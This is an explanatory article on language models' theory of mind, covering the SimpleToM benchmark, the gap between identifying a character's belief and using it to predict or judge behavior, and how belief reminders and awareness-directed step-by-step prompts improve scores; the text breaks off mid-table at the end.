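# How reminders and step-by-step reasoning help language models use the beliefs they infer

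## The gap between naming a belief and using it

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge and goals to others and reason from them. David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term in 1978, when they asked whether chimpanzees have this ability, and developmental psychologists soon adopted it to study children.

Much of that study concerns false beliefs, which people usually hold because they lack a piece of information. *Applying theory of mind* (Gu, 2024) retells the Sally-Anne task, in which Sally puts a marble in a box and somebody moves it to a jar while she is away. A child who can track Sally's belief will answer that she still thinks the marble is in the box. Psychologists prefer false beliefs to true ones because a child can answer correctly about a true belief without tracking it. If Sally had watched the move, a child could answer "in the jar" just by knowing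 where the marble is. Children develop the ability to track false beliefs between the ages of four and six, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026).

A large language model is a program trained on a vast body of text to predict how a text continues, and it can answer questions about a story. By one account, GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, did as well as people on false-belief tasks. But Tomer Ullman showed in 2023 that small changes to a story, like making an opaque bag transparent, could make the older GPT-3.5 fail a test it had passed in its original form. Later researchers traced many of these failures to a poor grasp of the physical world, such as what a person can see through a transparent bag, rather than to trouble representing beliefs. Models still do worse than people on harder tests. One is FANToM, a benchmark of conversations whose participants have heard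 different parts of what the others said. On its strictest score, GPT-4 got 12.3 in 2023 and GPT-5.5 got 67.4 in 2026, against 87.5 for people, according to *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

Most of this testing stops once the model has said what somebody believes or knows. Using that answer is a separate step. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, call recognizing a belief "explicit" theory of mind and using it to predict or evaluate behavior "applied" theory of mind. The distinction comes from clinical and developmental psychology, where researchers have described people who correctly identify what others believe but fail to use it to predict others' behavior.

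*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the stakes with the example of Matt, a professional athlete who often eats at a burger restaurant whose supplies contain a banned growth hormone. His AI assistant has read complaints about the contamination. If it predicts that Matt will refuse the burger, as if he had read them too, it has no reason to warn him. If Matt then failed a blood test, the same mistake would lead the assistant to conclude that he doped on purpose. A court that relied on an AI judge with this flaw might convict a woman for packing her husband contaminated carrots for lunch, though she couldn't have known about the bacteria.

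Both examples concern somebody else's action. A further step, which we can call strategic use, is to pursue a goal by choosing one's own action based on another agent's beliefs. *DialToM* (2026), a benchmark built on natural dialogues, adopts a similar division from Riemer and colleagues, in which "literal" theory of mind means predicting others' behavior and "functional" theory of mind means adapting one's own behavior to them. By these definitions, even a correct prediction about Matt's burger shows only literal theory of mind.

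### Three questions about a can of chips

Gu and colleagues built SimpleToM, a set of very short stories, to measure both explicit and applied theory of mind. The paper first appeared in October 2024, and a revised version with newer models followed at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. In the team's standard example, a can of Pringles has moldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The story comes with three questions.

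The mental-state question is whether Mary is likely to be aware that the chips are moldy. The behavior question is whether she will probably pay for the chips or report the mold next. For the judgment question, the model is told that Mary paid and has to decide whether that was reasonable.

Each answer depends on the one before. Mary will pay because she does not know about the mold; if she knew, she would report it. Paying is reasonable because a shopper who did not know would pay. A model that correctly answers "no" to the mental-state question has already identified the main fact it needs for the other two. It only has to add that people pay for groceries they have no reason to distrust. Because the story is short and simple, a wrong answer to the later questions is more likely to reflect a failure to use that fact than a failure to follow the plot.

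In every story, one sentence states the hidden fact and the other shows the character doing something with the object or person concerned. The stories avoid words such as "sees," "notices" and "thinks." Earlier benchmarks used them freely, in phrases like "Noor sees" or "Mei does not notice," so a model could get those items right by matching the word to the answer. Mary's story contains no such hint, and the model has to work out for itself that no one can see into a closed can of Pringles.

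Gu and colleagues chose ten kinds of hidden facts that a person would naturally not know. They drew partly on the economics of "lemons," goods with flaws that the buyer cannot detect before the sale.

| Kind of hidden information | Example | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Food in a grocery store | Milk that has gone bad through poor storage | 168 |
| Contents of a reused, labeled container | Yogurt in a KFC bag | 164 |
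| Contents of a personal bag or box | A new toy in a school bag | 142 |
| False premium labels | Ordinary fruit with "organic" stickers | 139 |
| Limits of a healthcare product | A drug with unreported side effects | 130 |
| Practices behind the scenes of a service | A chef who reuses an unwashed wok for days | 119 |
| Flaws in second-hand goods | A fridge that sometimes makes a loud noise | 99 |
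| Misconduct that nobody present saw | Cheating in an exam on another floor | 87 |
| Locked devices and accounts | Activity in someone else's utility account | 62 |
| Body features under clothing | A scar on the stomach | 37 |

The team wrote one seed story for each kind, then had GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus propose characters and objects and write each story at three levels of severity. For a bag of potato chips, the levels were mold, a dead cockroach, and several fried rats. A second round with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet brought the total to 3,600 stories.

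Three crowd workers, drawn from the 19 out of 100 who passed a qualifying test, then checked each story. They had to say whether the hidden fact was out of the ordinary, whether the character would be unlikely to notice it, whether the "unaware" action was likely only for somebody who did not know the fact, and whether the "aware" action was likely only for somebody who did. The team dropped a story if any worker answered "no" on any point. That left 1,147 stories, about 32%, and 3,441 questions. Each kind of story had started with 360 examples, but almost half of the grocery stories passed, compared with about a tenth of the stories about the body. The overall SimpleToM score therefore mostly reflects performance on stories about shopping, containers and commercial deception.

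The checks on the two actions matter most here. Human readers agreed, for each story, that the right behavior follows from what the character does not know. The checks also mean that every story involves a false belief, which matters for explaining why a prompt helps.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote some of the stories on which they later did badly. As authors, they also had to write the action that an unaware character would take, and their instructions stated that the character did not know the key fact. Between 29% and 33% of each author model's stories passed the filter, so with explicit instructions these models could produce the behavior that follows from ignorance at least some of the time.

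### What models answer by default

In the default condition, the model received a story, a question and two options, and replied with only the letter of its choice. Such a reply takes about two tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Gu and colleagues set the models' temperature, which controls how random the replies are, to zero. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for ordinary models, meaning those without special training to reason before they answer.

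| Model | Mental state | Behavior | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 97.8 | 58.2 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4.5-preview | 97.0 | 67.8 | 26.7 |
| GPT-4 | 96.6 | 63.0 | 19.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 98.3 | 64.4 | 9.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 87.2 | 23.6 | 16.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88.1 | 38.5 | 54.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5 | 7.6 | 29.1 |

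The larger models almost always answer correctly that Mary is unaware of the mold. They are much less accurate at predicting that she will pay, and when told that she paid, they usually call her decision unreasonable.

A model that guessed at random between two options would score about 50%, and over 1,147 stories its score would fall within about three points of that 95% of the time. Llama-3.1-405B scored only 10.0% on judgment, so its errors must be systematic. It calls Mary's purchase unreasonable, which would be correct if she knew about the mold. The mold is mentioned in the story's first sentence, which the reader and the model have seen but Mary has not. The score far below chance therefore suggests that the model consistently answers as if Mary knew what the reader knows.

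GPT-4o's 49.5% on behavior is harder to interpret. It is statistically indistinguishable from chance, but the model may not be guessing. It may mostly get some kinds of story right and others wrong, which would also average out to about 50%. Across models, behavior scores varied a great deal by kind of story. For stories about healthcare products, they came close to the mental-state scores, while for several other kinds they were much lower. Gu and colleagues suspect that safety training makes models more alert when a story involves health or drugs.

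The healthcare stories also show that a model's answer to one applied question does little to constrain its answer to the next. In one story, a sports therapist praises a recovery cream to an athlete but keeps quiet about a banned substance in it. Models tend to predict correctly that the athlete will buy the cream, then call the purchase unreasonable.

Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, make a similar mistake. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, gave nine frontier models the Director Task, which requires following instructions from a person, the director, who cannot see everything on display. When the models answered without first reasoning in writing, they responded from their own view instead of the director's on 78% of trials, a mistake called the egocentric error. The researchers liken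 that rate to children's performance rather than adults'.

The wording of the question is unlikely to explain the low judgment scores. "Reasonable" could be read as "turned out well," but Gu and colleagues also tried other wordings. They asked whether it was wrong of Mary to pay, replaced "not reasonable" with "irresponsible," and added a third option. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B never scored above 30% on any version. Telling GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer as a lawyer, a psychologist or some other character changed the scores only a little. The largest gain was Claude's as a lawyer, from 24.9% to 32.0% on judgment. Models might still treat any request for an evaluation as a request to evaluate the outcome, but a model that did so would still be failing to apply what it had said about Mary.

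Both applied questions mention the hidden fact that the chips are moldy. The behavior question offers "Report the moldy chips" as one of its two options, and the judgment question says that Mary did not do this. These mentions may lead a model to answer as if Mary knew about the mold. They cannot fully explain the errors, though, because the mental-state question mentions the same fact and the same models answer it almost perfectly.

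In the table, GPT-3.5 already fails the mental-state question, so its other scores are little help in judging whether it can apply a belief. Llama-3.1-8B gets 54.6% on judgment, more than five times the score of the much larger Llama model, but it seems to be close to guessing. In 33% of the stories it predicted the wrong behavior and still gave the right judgment, and in 17% it predicted the right behavior but gave the wrong judgment. Its scores also depend on how researchers extract its answers. Saxena and colleagues compared the probabilities that the model assigned to each option, instead of having it write a letter, and got 99.4% on mental state, 28.9% on behavior and 26.2% on judgment. The two setups may differ in other ways too, but scores from different studies are clearly not interchangeable, even for a model of the same name, so it is safest to compare a model with and without a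 prompt within one study.

All these figures describe models that answer immediately. A model can also write out intermediate steps first, which is called chain of thought. Because a language model generates each token based on all the text before it, its final answer can draw on those steps. If it writes that Mary cannot see into the can, it can use that sentence when choosing between paying and reporting as the answer. An ordinary model writes out steps when the prompt tells it to. A reasoning model has been trained to write a long chain of thought before every answer, through reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful outputs. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was an early example. It does better than the models in the table on both applied questions, but still scores lower on them than on the mental-state question.

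People's accuracy falls far less than the models' does. Gu and colleagues collected one crowd worker's response to each of 150 questions about 50 SimpleToM stories, five of each kind, and accuracy stayed high on mental state, behavior and judgment. If people get nine in ten right, 50 answers per type of question leave a margin of error of about eight points either way, which is too wide to set a precise human ceiling but narrow enough to distinguish human performance from 15%. The stories had also passed a filter that required human agreement, so they are easy for people almost by design. That is not a serious flaw here, because the test is meant to find out whether models draw an inference that people find obvious.

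### Measuring the gap

The explicit-to-applied gap is the difference between a model's accuracy on mental-state questions and its accuracy on an applied question. With $A_{\text{mental}}$ for accuracy on mental-state questions and $A_{\text{applied}}$ for accuracy on either behavior or judgment questions,

$$\text{gap} = A_{\text{mental}} - A_{\text{applied}}$$

GPT-4o's gap is 95.6 − 49.5 = 46.1 percentage points on behavior and 95.6 − 15.3 = 80.3 points on judgment. To estimate the uncertainty in such gaps, Gu and colleagues resampled the stories 10,000 times and recomputed the gaps each time. For GPT-4o, 95% of the results fell between 43.2 and 49.1 points for behavior and between 78.0 and 82.7 for judgment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has gaps of 30.9 points on behavior and 73.0 on judgment, and Llama-3.1-405B has gaps of 39.6 and 87.8.

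Saxena and colleagues use the same formula but combine behavior and judgment into one applied score. For GPT-4o, that would give a single gap of 63.2 points, which describes neither task well. An overall average is even more misleading. GPT-4o names nearly every belief correctly and then reasons as though it had not, but a reader who saw only its 53.5% average over all three kinds of question might conclude that it had no grasp of the stories.

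A model can have a small gap because it does poorly on both tasks, as GPT-3.5 does with a gap of only 7.4 points on judgment. Readers therefore need to look at the scores as well as the gap.

To compare remedies one also needs to know how much of the gap each of them removes. If $A_{\text{before}}$ and $A_{\text{after}}$ are the applied scores without and with an intervention, then

$$\text{share of the gap closed} = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{mental}} - A_{\text{before}}}$$

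Here $A_{\text{mental}}$ is the default mental-state score. The simplest remedy that Gu and colleagues tried was to repeat the mental-state question, with the model's own answer, before the behavior question. This raised GPT-4o's behavior score from 49.5% to 82.8%, a gain of 33.3 points. The gap was 46.1 points, so the share closed is 33.3 / 46.1, or about 72%. A share of 100% would mean that the model predicts behavior as reliably as it names beliefs. The share is negative if an intervention lowers the behavior score.

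The share of the gap closed can make an intervention look more effective than it is on judgment questions, because GPT-4o starts far below chance. Raising its score from 15.3% to 50% would close 43% of the gap, but the model would still do no better than chance. It would have stopped systematically blaming people for what they could not know, but it would not yet be judging them correctly. For judgment questions, the score after the intervention therefore matters at least as much as the share of the gap closed.

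The default scores come from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B, which were released in 2024, and much stronger models have appeared since. There is less evidence on whether newer models still have the gap when they answer without reasoning. In *Jev-ToM*, Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026) ran 891 SimpleToM questions on models that returned only the label of an option. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna got 49.7% right, the older GPT-4o-mini 57.7% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 67.0%. These totals combine the types of question, so they cannot show where the errors fall. If the three types were equally common and GPT-5.6-Luna named beliefs as well as GPT-4o does, its applied scores would average about 27%. That is conjecture, but the totals give no sign that newer models have closed the gap when they answer without reasoning. The 2024 models are still the natural baseline because Gu and colleagues tested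 their main prompts on the same three models and the same stories, so each gain can be compared directly with the default score.

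## Reminding the model of what it has just inferred

We call the method that helped GPT-4o predict behavior a belief reminder. Gu and colleagues first ask the mental-state question on its own and record the reply. They give the model the story again, followed by the mental-state question, the recorded reply, and the behavior or judgment question. The model again answers with only a letter, so it cannot reason in writing.

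The researchers do not correct the recorded reply, so a model that wrongly answered that Mary knows about the mold is given that wrong answer as its reminder. If the reply was right, the reminder adds nothing about Mary that the model had not already inferred from the same two sentences, and the prompt contains no instruction to use it.

This makes the reminder a fairly direct test of where the model fails. The psychologist Ian Apperly distinguishes between inferring what somebody believes, storing it and using it. With a correct reminder in the prompt, the model no longer has to infer or store the belief. If it still predicts that Mary will report the mold, it has failed to use the belief.

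### Results for eight models

The table gives the percentage of correct answers without and with the reminder.

| Model | Mental state | Behavior, default | Behavior, reminder | Judgment, default | Judgment, reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 96.9 | 24.9 | 84.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 98.3 | 64.4 | 93.5 | 9.6 | 41.3 |
| GPT-4 | 96.6 | 63.0 | 90.1 | 19.5 | 54.0 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 97.8 | 58.2 | 89.5 | 10.0 | 25.8 |
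| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 82.8 | 15.3 | 42.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 87.2 | 23.6 | 61.1 | 16.7 | 30.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88.1 | 38.5 | 59.8 | 54.6 | 27.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5 | 7.6 | 12.2 | 29.1 | 53.0 |

With the reminder, every model except GPT-3.5 gains between 21 and 38 points on behavior prediction. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's behavior score ends up one point below its mental-state score, so it now predicts actions about as reliably as it identifies beliefs. The larger models can evidently infer "Mary will pay" from "Mary does not know," but they often don't do so without the reminder.

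Even a correct reminder does not always work. GPT-4o names the belief correctly in 95.6% of the stories but predicts the right behavior in only 82.8%. In at least 12.8% of the stories, then, it has its own correct answer in the prompt and still predicts what a person who knew the hidden fact would do. The corresponding figure is at least 8.3% for Llama-3.1-405B and at least 26.1% for Claude 3 Haiku.

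Judgment scores improve much less. For GPT-4o, the share of the gap closed is

$$\frac{42.2 - 15.3}{95.6 - 15.3} = \frac{26.9}{80.3} \approx 33\%$$

compared with about 72% on behavior. The contrast is sharper for Llama-3.1-405B and milder for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Model | Share of behavior gap closed | Share of judgment gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 79% | 18% |
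| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97% | 81% |

With the reminder in the prompt, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores far above the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4 is barely above it, and GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus are still clearly below it, so they still call most of these innocent actions unreasonable. Claude 3 Opus's behavior score with the reminder is within four points of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but its judgment score is less than half as high. A model that is good at using a belief to predict an action evidently won't always use it to evaluate one.

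### Two models that the reminder does not help

GPT-3.5 answers the mental-state question correctly in only 36.5% of the stories, so in most of them its reminder contains the wrong belief. If it has just answered that Mary knows about the mold, predicting that she will report it is consistent with that answer. But wrong reminders explain only part of its low behavior score. A model that always followed its reminder would score 36.5%, while GPT-3.5 scores 12.2%. Even if all of its correct predictions came in stories where the reminder was right, it followed only about a third of the correct reminders.

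Its judgment score rises from 29.1% to 53.0%, but this gain is hard to attribute to the inferred belief. In at least 16.5% of the stories (53.0 minus 36.5), it called the action reasonable right after answering that the character knew about the problem. This is like saying that Mary knew the chips were moldy and that buying them was reasonable. The reminder seems to have made it less inclined to answer "not reasonable" by default, leaving it close to guessing.

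Llama-3.1-8B's results are more puzzling. It identifies the belief correctly in 88.1% of the stories and gains 21 points on behavior, but its judgment score falls from 54.6% to 27.2%. The share of the gap closed is about −82%, meaning the gap widened.

The original 54.6% was close to chance, so the model probably had little understanding to lose. With the reminder, it makes the same systematic error that larger models make by default. Repeating the hidden fact may draw more attention to the mold, or the "No" in the reminder may nudge the model toward "Not reasonable," but both explanations are guesses. When Saxena and colleagues tested the reminder on the same model with their own scoring method, the score instead rose from 26.2% to 34.0%. The two studies differ much more in the default score than in the score with the reminder, so the original default score may be the unusual one.

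### The content of the belief and the signal that it matters

A belief reminder gives the model the belief itself, that Mary does not know about the mold. It also signals that beliefs matter here, because a question about awareness comes just before the question the model has to answer. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the reminder alerts the model that awareness may be relevant.

*Mind Your Theory* (Wagner, Alon and colleagues, 2024) provides theoretical grounds for keeping these ingredients apart. It describes theory of mind as two steps. A person first decides whether to reason about another mind, and how deeply, and then works out what the other person believes. Wagner, Alon and colleagues argue that tests of language models mostly measure the second step, because the wording of the questions makes it obvious that somebody's belief is at issue.

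To check this, Wagner and colleagues had models identify how many levels of belief were involved in each question from two benchmarks, FANToM and Hi-ToM. A question about what Anne thinks involves one level, and a question about what Anne thinks Sally thinks involves two. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at this, but GPT-3.5 struggled. The difficulty for a capable model, then, lies in something other than recognizing that such questions concern beliefs.

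SimpleToM's behavior question, by contrast, asks what Mary will do without mentioning awareness, so the model has to recognize for itself that her knowledge matters. If a model can infer her belief when asked but otherwise doesn't consider it, a signal that the belief matters should be enough to correct its answer. The signal alone should help little if the model already considers the belief but reasons badly from it.

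Gu's team also tested two system prompts (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's question) that nearly separate these factors. The vague version tells the model to consider all aspects of the input, "including the mental state of all the entities involved." The specific version adds the example "think carefully about what each person is aware or not aware of." Neither prompt includes what Mary knows, and the replies stay as short as before.

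| Model and question | Default | Vague prompt | Specific prompt | Reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, behavior | 49.5 | 47.3 | 68.6 | 82.8 |
| Llama-3.1-405B, behavior | 58.2 | 64.5 | 83.3 | 89.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, behavior | 67.0 | 68.9 | 88.9 | 96.9 |
| GPT-4o, judgment | 15.3 | 14.9 | 20.5 | 42.2 |
| Llama-3.1-405B, judgment | 10.0 | 9.9 | 15.4 | 25.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judgment | 24.9 | 27.1 | 52.2 | 84.1 |

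The vague prompt has little effect, changing behavior scores by between −2.2 and +6.3 points and judgment scores by about two points at most. Mental states include emotions, desires and intentions as well as knowledge, so a model could follow this instruction without working out whether Mary can see into the can.

The specific prompt raises behavior scores by 19.1 to 25.1 points, which is 57% of the reminder's gain for GPT-4o, 73% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 80% for Llama-3.1-405B. It therefore achieves most of the reminder's gain in behavior prediction without supplying the belief. The models can't be copying an earlier answer, because the prompt contains none, and they write nothing before choosing a letter. They probably infer what Mary knows and apply it in a single step once an instruction points them to awareness. This fits the idea that they fail by default largely because they don't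 consider the belief.

Every character in SimpleToM is unaware of the hidden fact, so a model would also score higher if the word "aware" merely made it more likely to assume ignorance, whatever the story. Scores on these stories alone cannot rule out this less impressive explanation.

The rest of the reminder's gain, between 6 and 14 points on behavior, may not come entirely from its content either. The reminder also gives a clearer signal than the system prompt, because it names Mary and the mold and sits right next to the question, while the system prompt refers to "each person" in general. A cleaner comparison would include the mental-state question in the prompt but leave out the answer.

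Supplying the content is not always enough, either. In one *DialToM* test, a model receives a full profile of a speaker's mental state (beliefs, desires, intentions, emotions, knowledge and trust) but not the dialogue, and has to pick which of four continuations fits the profile. Most of the 14 models scored near or below the 25% that guessing would give, although most could infer such states from a dialogue at least 80% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro, a reasoning model from Google, got about 83%. A domain expert answered all 20 sampled items correctly.

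That test is much harder than SimpleToM, partly by design. The four continuations are very similar, and human checkers disagreed often enough that the researchers kept only 54.3% of the items. Models also did better as the researchers restored more of the dialogue. In SimpleToM, the model sees the whole story and chooses between only two actions, so very little reasoning remains once the belief is in the prompt. The reminder's success on behavior questions therefore shows that large models can make a short inference from a belief to an action, and we should not expect the same gains where the inference is long.

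The reminder also relies on a person who has already decided to ask whether Mary knows about the mold. An assistant helping Matt, the athlete with the contaminated burger, is given no such question. It must pick, from everything it has read, the one complaint that Matt has not seen and that would change what he does. For this reason Gu calls such techniques "hand-holding" and argues that a robust model should do well without them. That is a fair standard for a model in use. But a gain that depends on help is still informative about what a model is able to do, as long as we count choosing the question as part of the help.

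### Why judgment resists

With the specific system prompt, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B gain only about five points on judgment, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reaches 52.2%, which is about chance. The specific prompt produces 19% of the reminder's judgment gain for GPT-4o, 34% for Llama-3.1-405B and 46% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each model, this share is smaller than the share on behavior. Spelling out the belief seems to matter more when a model has to evaluate an action than when it has to predict one.

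The reminder supplies Mary's belief, but the model still has to work out what a sensible shopper with that belief would do and compare this with what Mary did. It also has to judge whether she acted reasonably based on what she knew when she paid, not on what was in the can. Common-law courts often apply a similar standard when they ask whether a defendant had a guilty mind as well as whether he committed a guilty act.

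Gu and colleagues attribute the low scores to the length of this chain of inferences, but their results suggest that length is only part of the cause. With the reminder, Llama-3.1-405B predicts the right behavior in 89.5% of the stories but gives the right judgment in only 25.8%. In at least 63.7% of the stories, then, it correctly predicts what the unaware character will do but, when asked separately, calls that action unreasonable. The figure for Claude 3 Opus is at least 52.2%.

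A model may not use its behavior prediction when it judges the behavior, just as it did not use the belief when it predicted the behavior. If so, adding its prediction to the prompt should help. Alternatively, the model may judge buying moldy chips to be a bad choice regardless of what the buyer knew. In that case the extra reminder would do little, because the model would still judge Mary's choice to be bad after being reminded that she was going to pay.

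In one published example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet seems to apply too strict a standard of reasonableness. William has a large, infected spider bite on his lower stomach, and a coworker invites him to the company's beach volleyball tournament. The model was asked whether it was reasonable for the coworker to expect an enthusiastic yes instead of suggesting that William see a doctor. Reasoning in writing, with an instruction to consider what each person was aware of, it noted that the story does not state whether the coworker knew about the bite. It still concluded that the expectation was unreasonable "regardless of awareness of the specific issue," because William might have had some reason to decline. By that standard, few people who invite someone to a volleyball game could reasonably expect an enthusiastic yes.

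When the researchers added the reminder, the model started from the inference that the coworker probably didn't know about the bite. It reasoned that she had no cause to suspect a health problem and judged her expectation reasonable. The first prompt had already instructed the model to consider awareness, but the model had raised the question of whether she knew without answering it. The reminder supplied the answer. A single example can't show how common this error is. Across the whole test, combining the reminder with written reasoning brought all three models above 90% on judgment.

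## Asking the model to think step by step

Reasoning in writing lets a model work out what Mary knows before it chooses an answer. Gu and colleagues tried two ways of asking models to reason this way, using the same stories and three models as in their tests of the system prompts.

The researchers' plain step-by-step prompt follows the question and reads "Think step by step to arrive at an answer." The model has to explain its reasoning first and then give its answer as a letter. The awareness-directed prompt adds one sentence, "Think carefully about what each person is aware or not aware of." This sentence names no character or hidden fact, so the researchers could use it unchanged in scenarios about moldy chips, locked accounts and second-hand fridges.

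| Model and question | Default | Plain prompt | Directed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, behavior | 49.5 | 62.8 | 87.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, behavior | 67.0 | 77.2 | 92.7 |
| Llama-3.1-405B, behavior | 58.2 | 57.2 | 87.5 |
| GPT-4o, judgment | 15.3 | 39.2 | 86.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judgment | 24.9 | 39.4 | 77.8 |
| Llama-3.1-405B, judgment | 10.0 | 35.2 | 79.9 |

On behavior, the plain prompt closes 29% of the gap for GPT-4o and 33% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Llama-3.1-405B's score falls by one point, but each of its two scores has a margin of error of 2.9 points, so the plain prompt probably makes no difference. With the extra sentence, the prompt closes between 74% and 83% of the gap for all three models.

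The plain prompt raises judgment scores by 15 to 25 points, but all the scores stay clearly below the 50% expected from guessing. Even after reasoning at length about a two-sentence story, the models call most of these innocent actions unreasonable. The extra sentence raises the scores by another 38 to 48 points.

Some of the plain prompt's gain on judgment may have little to do with reasoning. Saxena and colleagues gave three smaller models a step-by-step instruction but compared the probabilities of the answer options immediately, so the models wrote no reasoning. Behavior scores rose or fell by about four points at most. But Llama-3.1-8B's judgment score rose from 26.2% to 38.3%, while the other two models gained less than five points on judgment. When a model starts far below chance, anything that makes its usual error less consistent will raise its score.

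Results on other benchmarks are mixed. According to *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), step-by-step prompting helped little on HiToM but raised ordinary models' scores on more recent tests.

### The snake in the toolbox

Gu and colleagues published GPT-4o's reasoning about one story under both prompts. Emily has an extremely venomous snake in her toolbox, and her neighbor sees her carrying the toolbox toward the community garden. The model has to predict whether the neighbor will offer to help or keep a safe distance and alert animal control. When GPT-4o replied with only a letter, it predicted that the neighbor would keep away and alert animal control.

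With the plain prompt, GPT-4o made the same choice and gave reasons. It first restated that there was a venomous snake in the toolbox, then noted that the neighbor sees Emily carrying the toolbox. The right answer follows from this second point, because the toolbox is all the neighbor can see, but GPT-4o drew no conclusion from it. Instead, it returned to the snake and wrote that "the neighbor's primary concern would likely be safety."

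GPT-4o then compared the two options. It wrote that the neighbor, "upon knowing or suspecting" that the snake was there, would put safety first. This was its only mention of what the neighbor might know, and it assumed knowledge that the neighbor lacks. It added that anyone who helped carry the toolbox would risk a bite and that calling animal control was the more logical response. This would be good advice for someone who had read the story, but GPT-4o had worked out the safest choice when it was asked to predict what the neighbor would do.

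With the directed prompt, GPT-4o went through the same points in the same order. It restated that the snake was in the toolbox and that the neighbor sees Emily with the toolbox, but this time it added to each point that the neighbor does not know about the snake. When it reached the options, it wrote that alerting animal control would be appropriate "if the neighbor knew about the venomous snake," but that the story did not indicate this. It chose the offer of help because the neighbor sees only somebody carrying a heavy toolbox.

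The two answers diverge as soon as GPT-4o writes down what the neighbor does not know. The prompt only got the model to look for that fact, which nobody had supplied, and the correct prediction followed easily.

One published example can't show how often the plain prompt fails this way, and a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer. It would help to count how many plain-prompt answers mention awareness and check whether those are the correct ones.

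### Why more reasoning does so little

Wagner and colleagues separate the decision to reason about another mind from the reasoning that follows, and name the errors that can occur at each step. A model makes a type B error when it fails to consider somebody's beliefs although the task requires it, and a type C error when it considers them but reasons badly. They did not test SimpleToM, but their scheme fits the snake story well. GPT-4o's answer under the plain prompt contains a type B error. Its inferences are reasonable enough, but they start from the snake instead of from what the neighbor can see.

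This explains why the plain prompt is so weak. It gives a model more room to reason but, unlike the directed prompt, doesn't specify what to reason about. If the reasoning never covers what the neighbor knows, more of it only adds support for the wrong answer. Gu and colleagues similarly point out that a model with time to reason may still leave out the crucial element of a task, or may include it and then not apply it.

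In Wagner and colleagues' own tests, GPT-4o correctly identified how many levels of belief a question involved 92% of the time on HiToM and 86% on FANToM, even without written reasoning. This might seem to contradict the account above, because the model seems to have little trouble recognizing when beliefs matter.

However, the researchers had told the models to count only the beliefs that a question mentions explicitly. Under their instructions, a question about where John walks his dog involves zero levels of belief, even though John's choice depends on what he thinks. "What will Mary likely do next?" would also count as zero. A model could therefore get a perfect score on this test without inferring that Mary's next action depends on whether she knows about the mold.

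### Pointing to awareness and leaving room to reason

The directed prompt both points the model to awareness and has it reason in writing. The specific system prompt described earlier contains almost the same sentence, but with it the model still replies with a single letter. Comparing the two shows roughly how much the reminder and the written reasoning each contribute. The comparison isn't exact, because the system prompt comes before the story and also mentions mental states in general.

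On behavior questions, pointing the model to awareness is often enough, even without written reasoning. Llama-3.1-405B then reaches 83.3% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 88.9%, both about four points below their scores with the directed prompt. GPT-4o benefits more from written reasoning, which raises its score from 68.6% to 87.4%.

On judgment questions, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B need both a pointer to awareness and written reasoning. The pointer alone raises GPT-4o's score from 15.3% to 20.5%, and written reasoning alone raises it to 39.2%. The directed prompt, which combines the two, raises it to 86.7%, compared with about 44% if the separate gains simply added up. Llama-3.1-405B scores 79.9% with the directed prompt, compared with a sum of about 41%. The difference is smaller for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scores 77.8%, compared with a sum of 67%.

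A likely reason is that judging Mary takes a longer chain of inferences than predicting what she will do. A large model can often infer her next action in one short step without writing anything, but writing down each intermediate result and building on it helps the model reach a judgment.

### When the model considers awareness and still gets it wrong

Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 22.2% of the judgment questions wrong even with the directed prompt. Its answer about William's spider bite, from the last section, shows one way this can happen.

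Claude noted that the story doesn't say whether the coworker knew about the bite. It reasoned that a coworker who knew should suggest medical attention, and one who didn't should at least be open to the idea that William might not want to play. It then decided that expecting an enthusiastic yes was unreasonable in both cases.

The snake story doesn't state what the neighbor knows either. GPT-4o concluded from this omission that the neighbor didn't know, whereas Claude treated the coworker's knowledge as an open question. But a bite on the lower stomach is normally covered by clothing, and Claude answers 97.9% of the mental-state questions correctly when asked directly.

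The belief reminder helps here because the mental-state question asks what is likely and allows only "yes" or "no," so Claude has to commit to an answer before it starts to reason. With the reminder in the prompt, Claude started from the premise that the coworker probably didn't know about the condition and concluded that it would be unreasonable to expect medical suggestions about it.

Claude's original mistake was a type C error in Wagner and colleagues' terms. Claude had considered the coworker's awareness but had not reasoned well about it, so another instruction to consider awareness would probably not have helped.

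Across the whole test, the reminder and the directed prompt work better together than the directed prompt does alone.

| Model | Behavior, both | Judgment, both | Average, all three questions |
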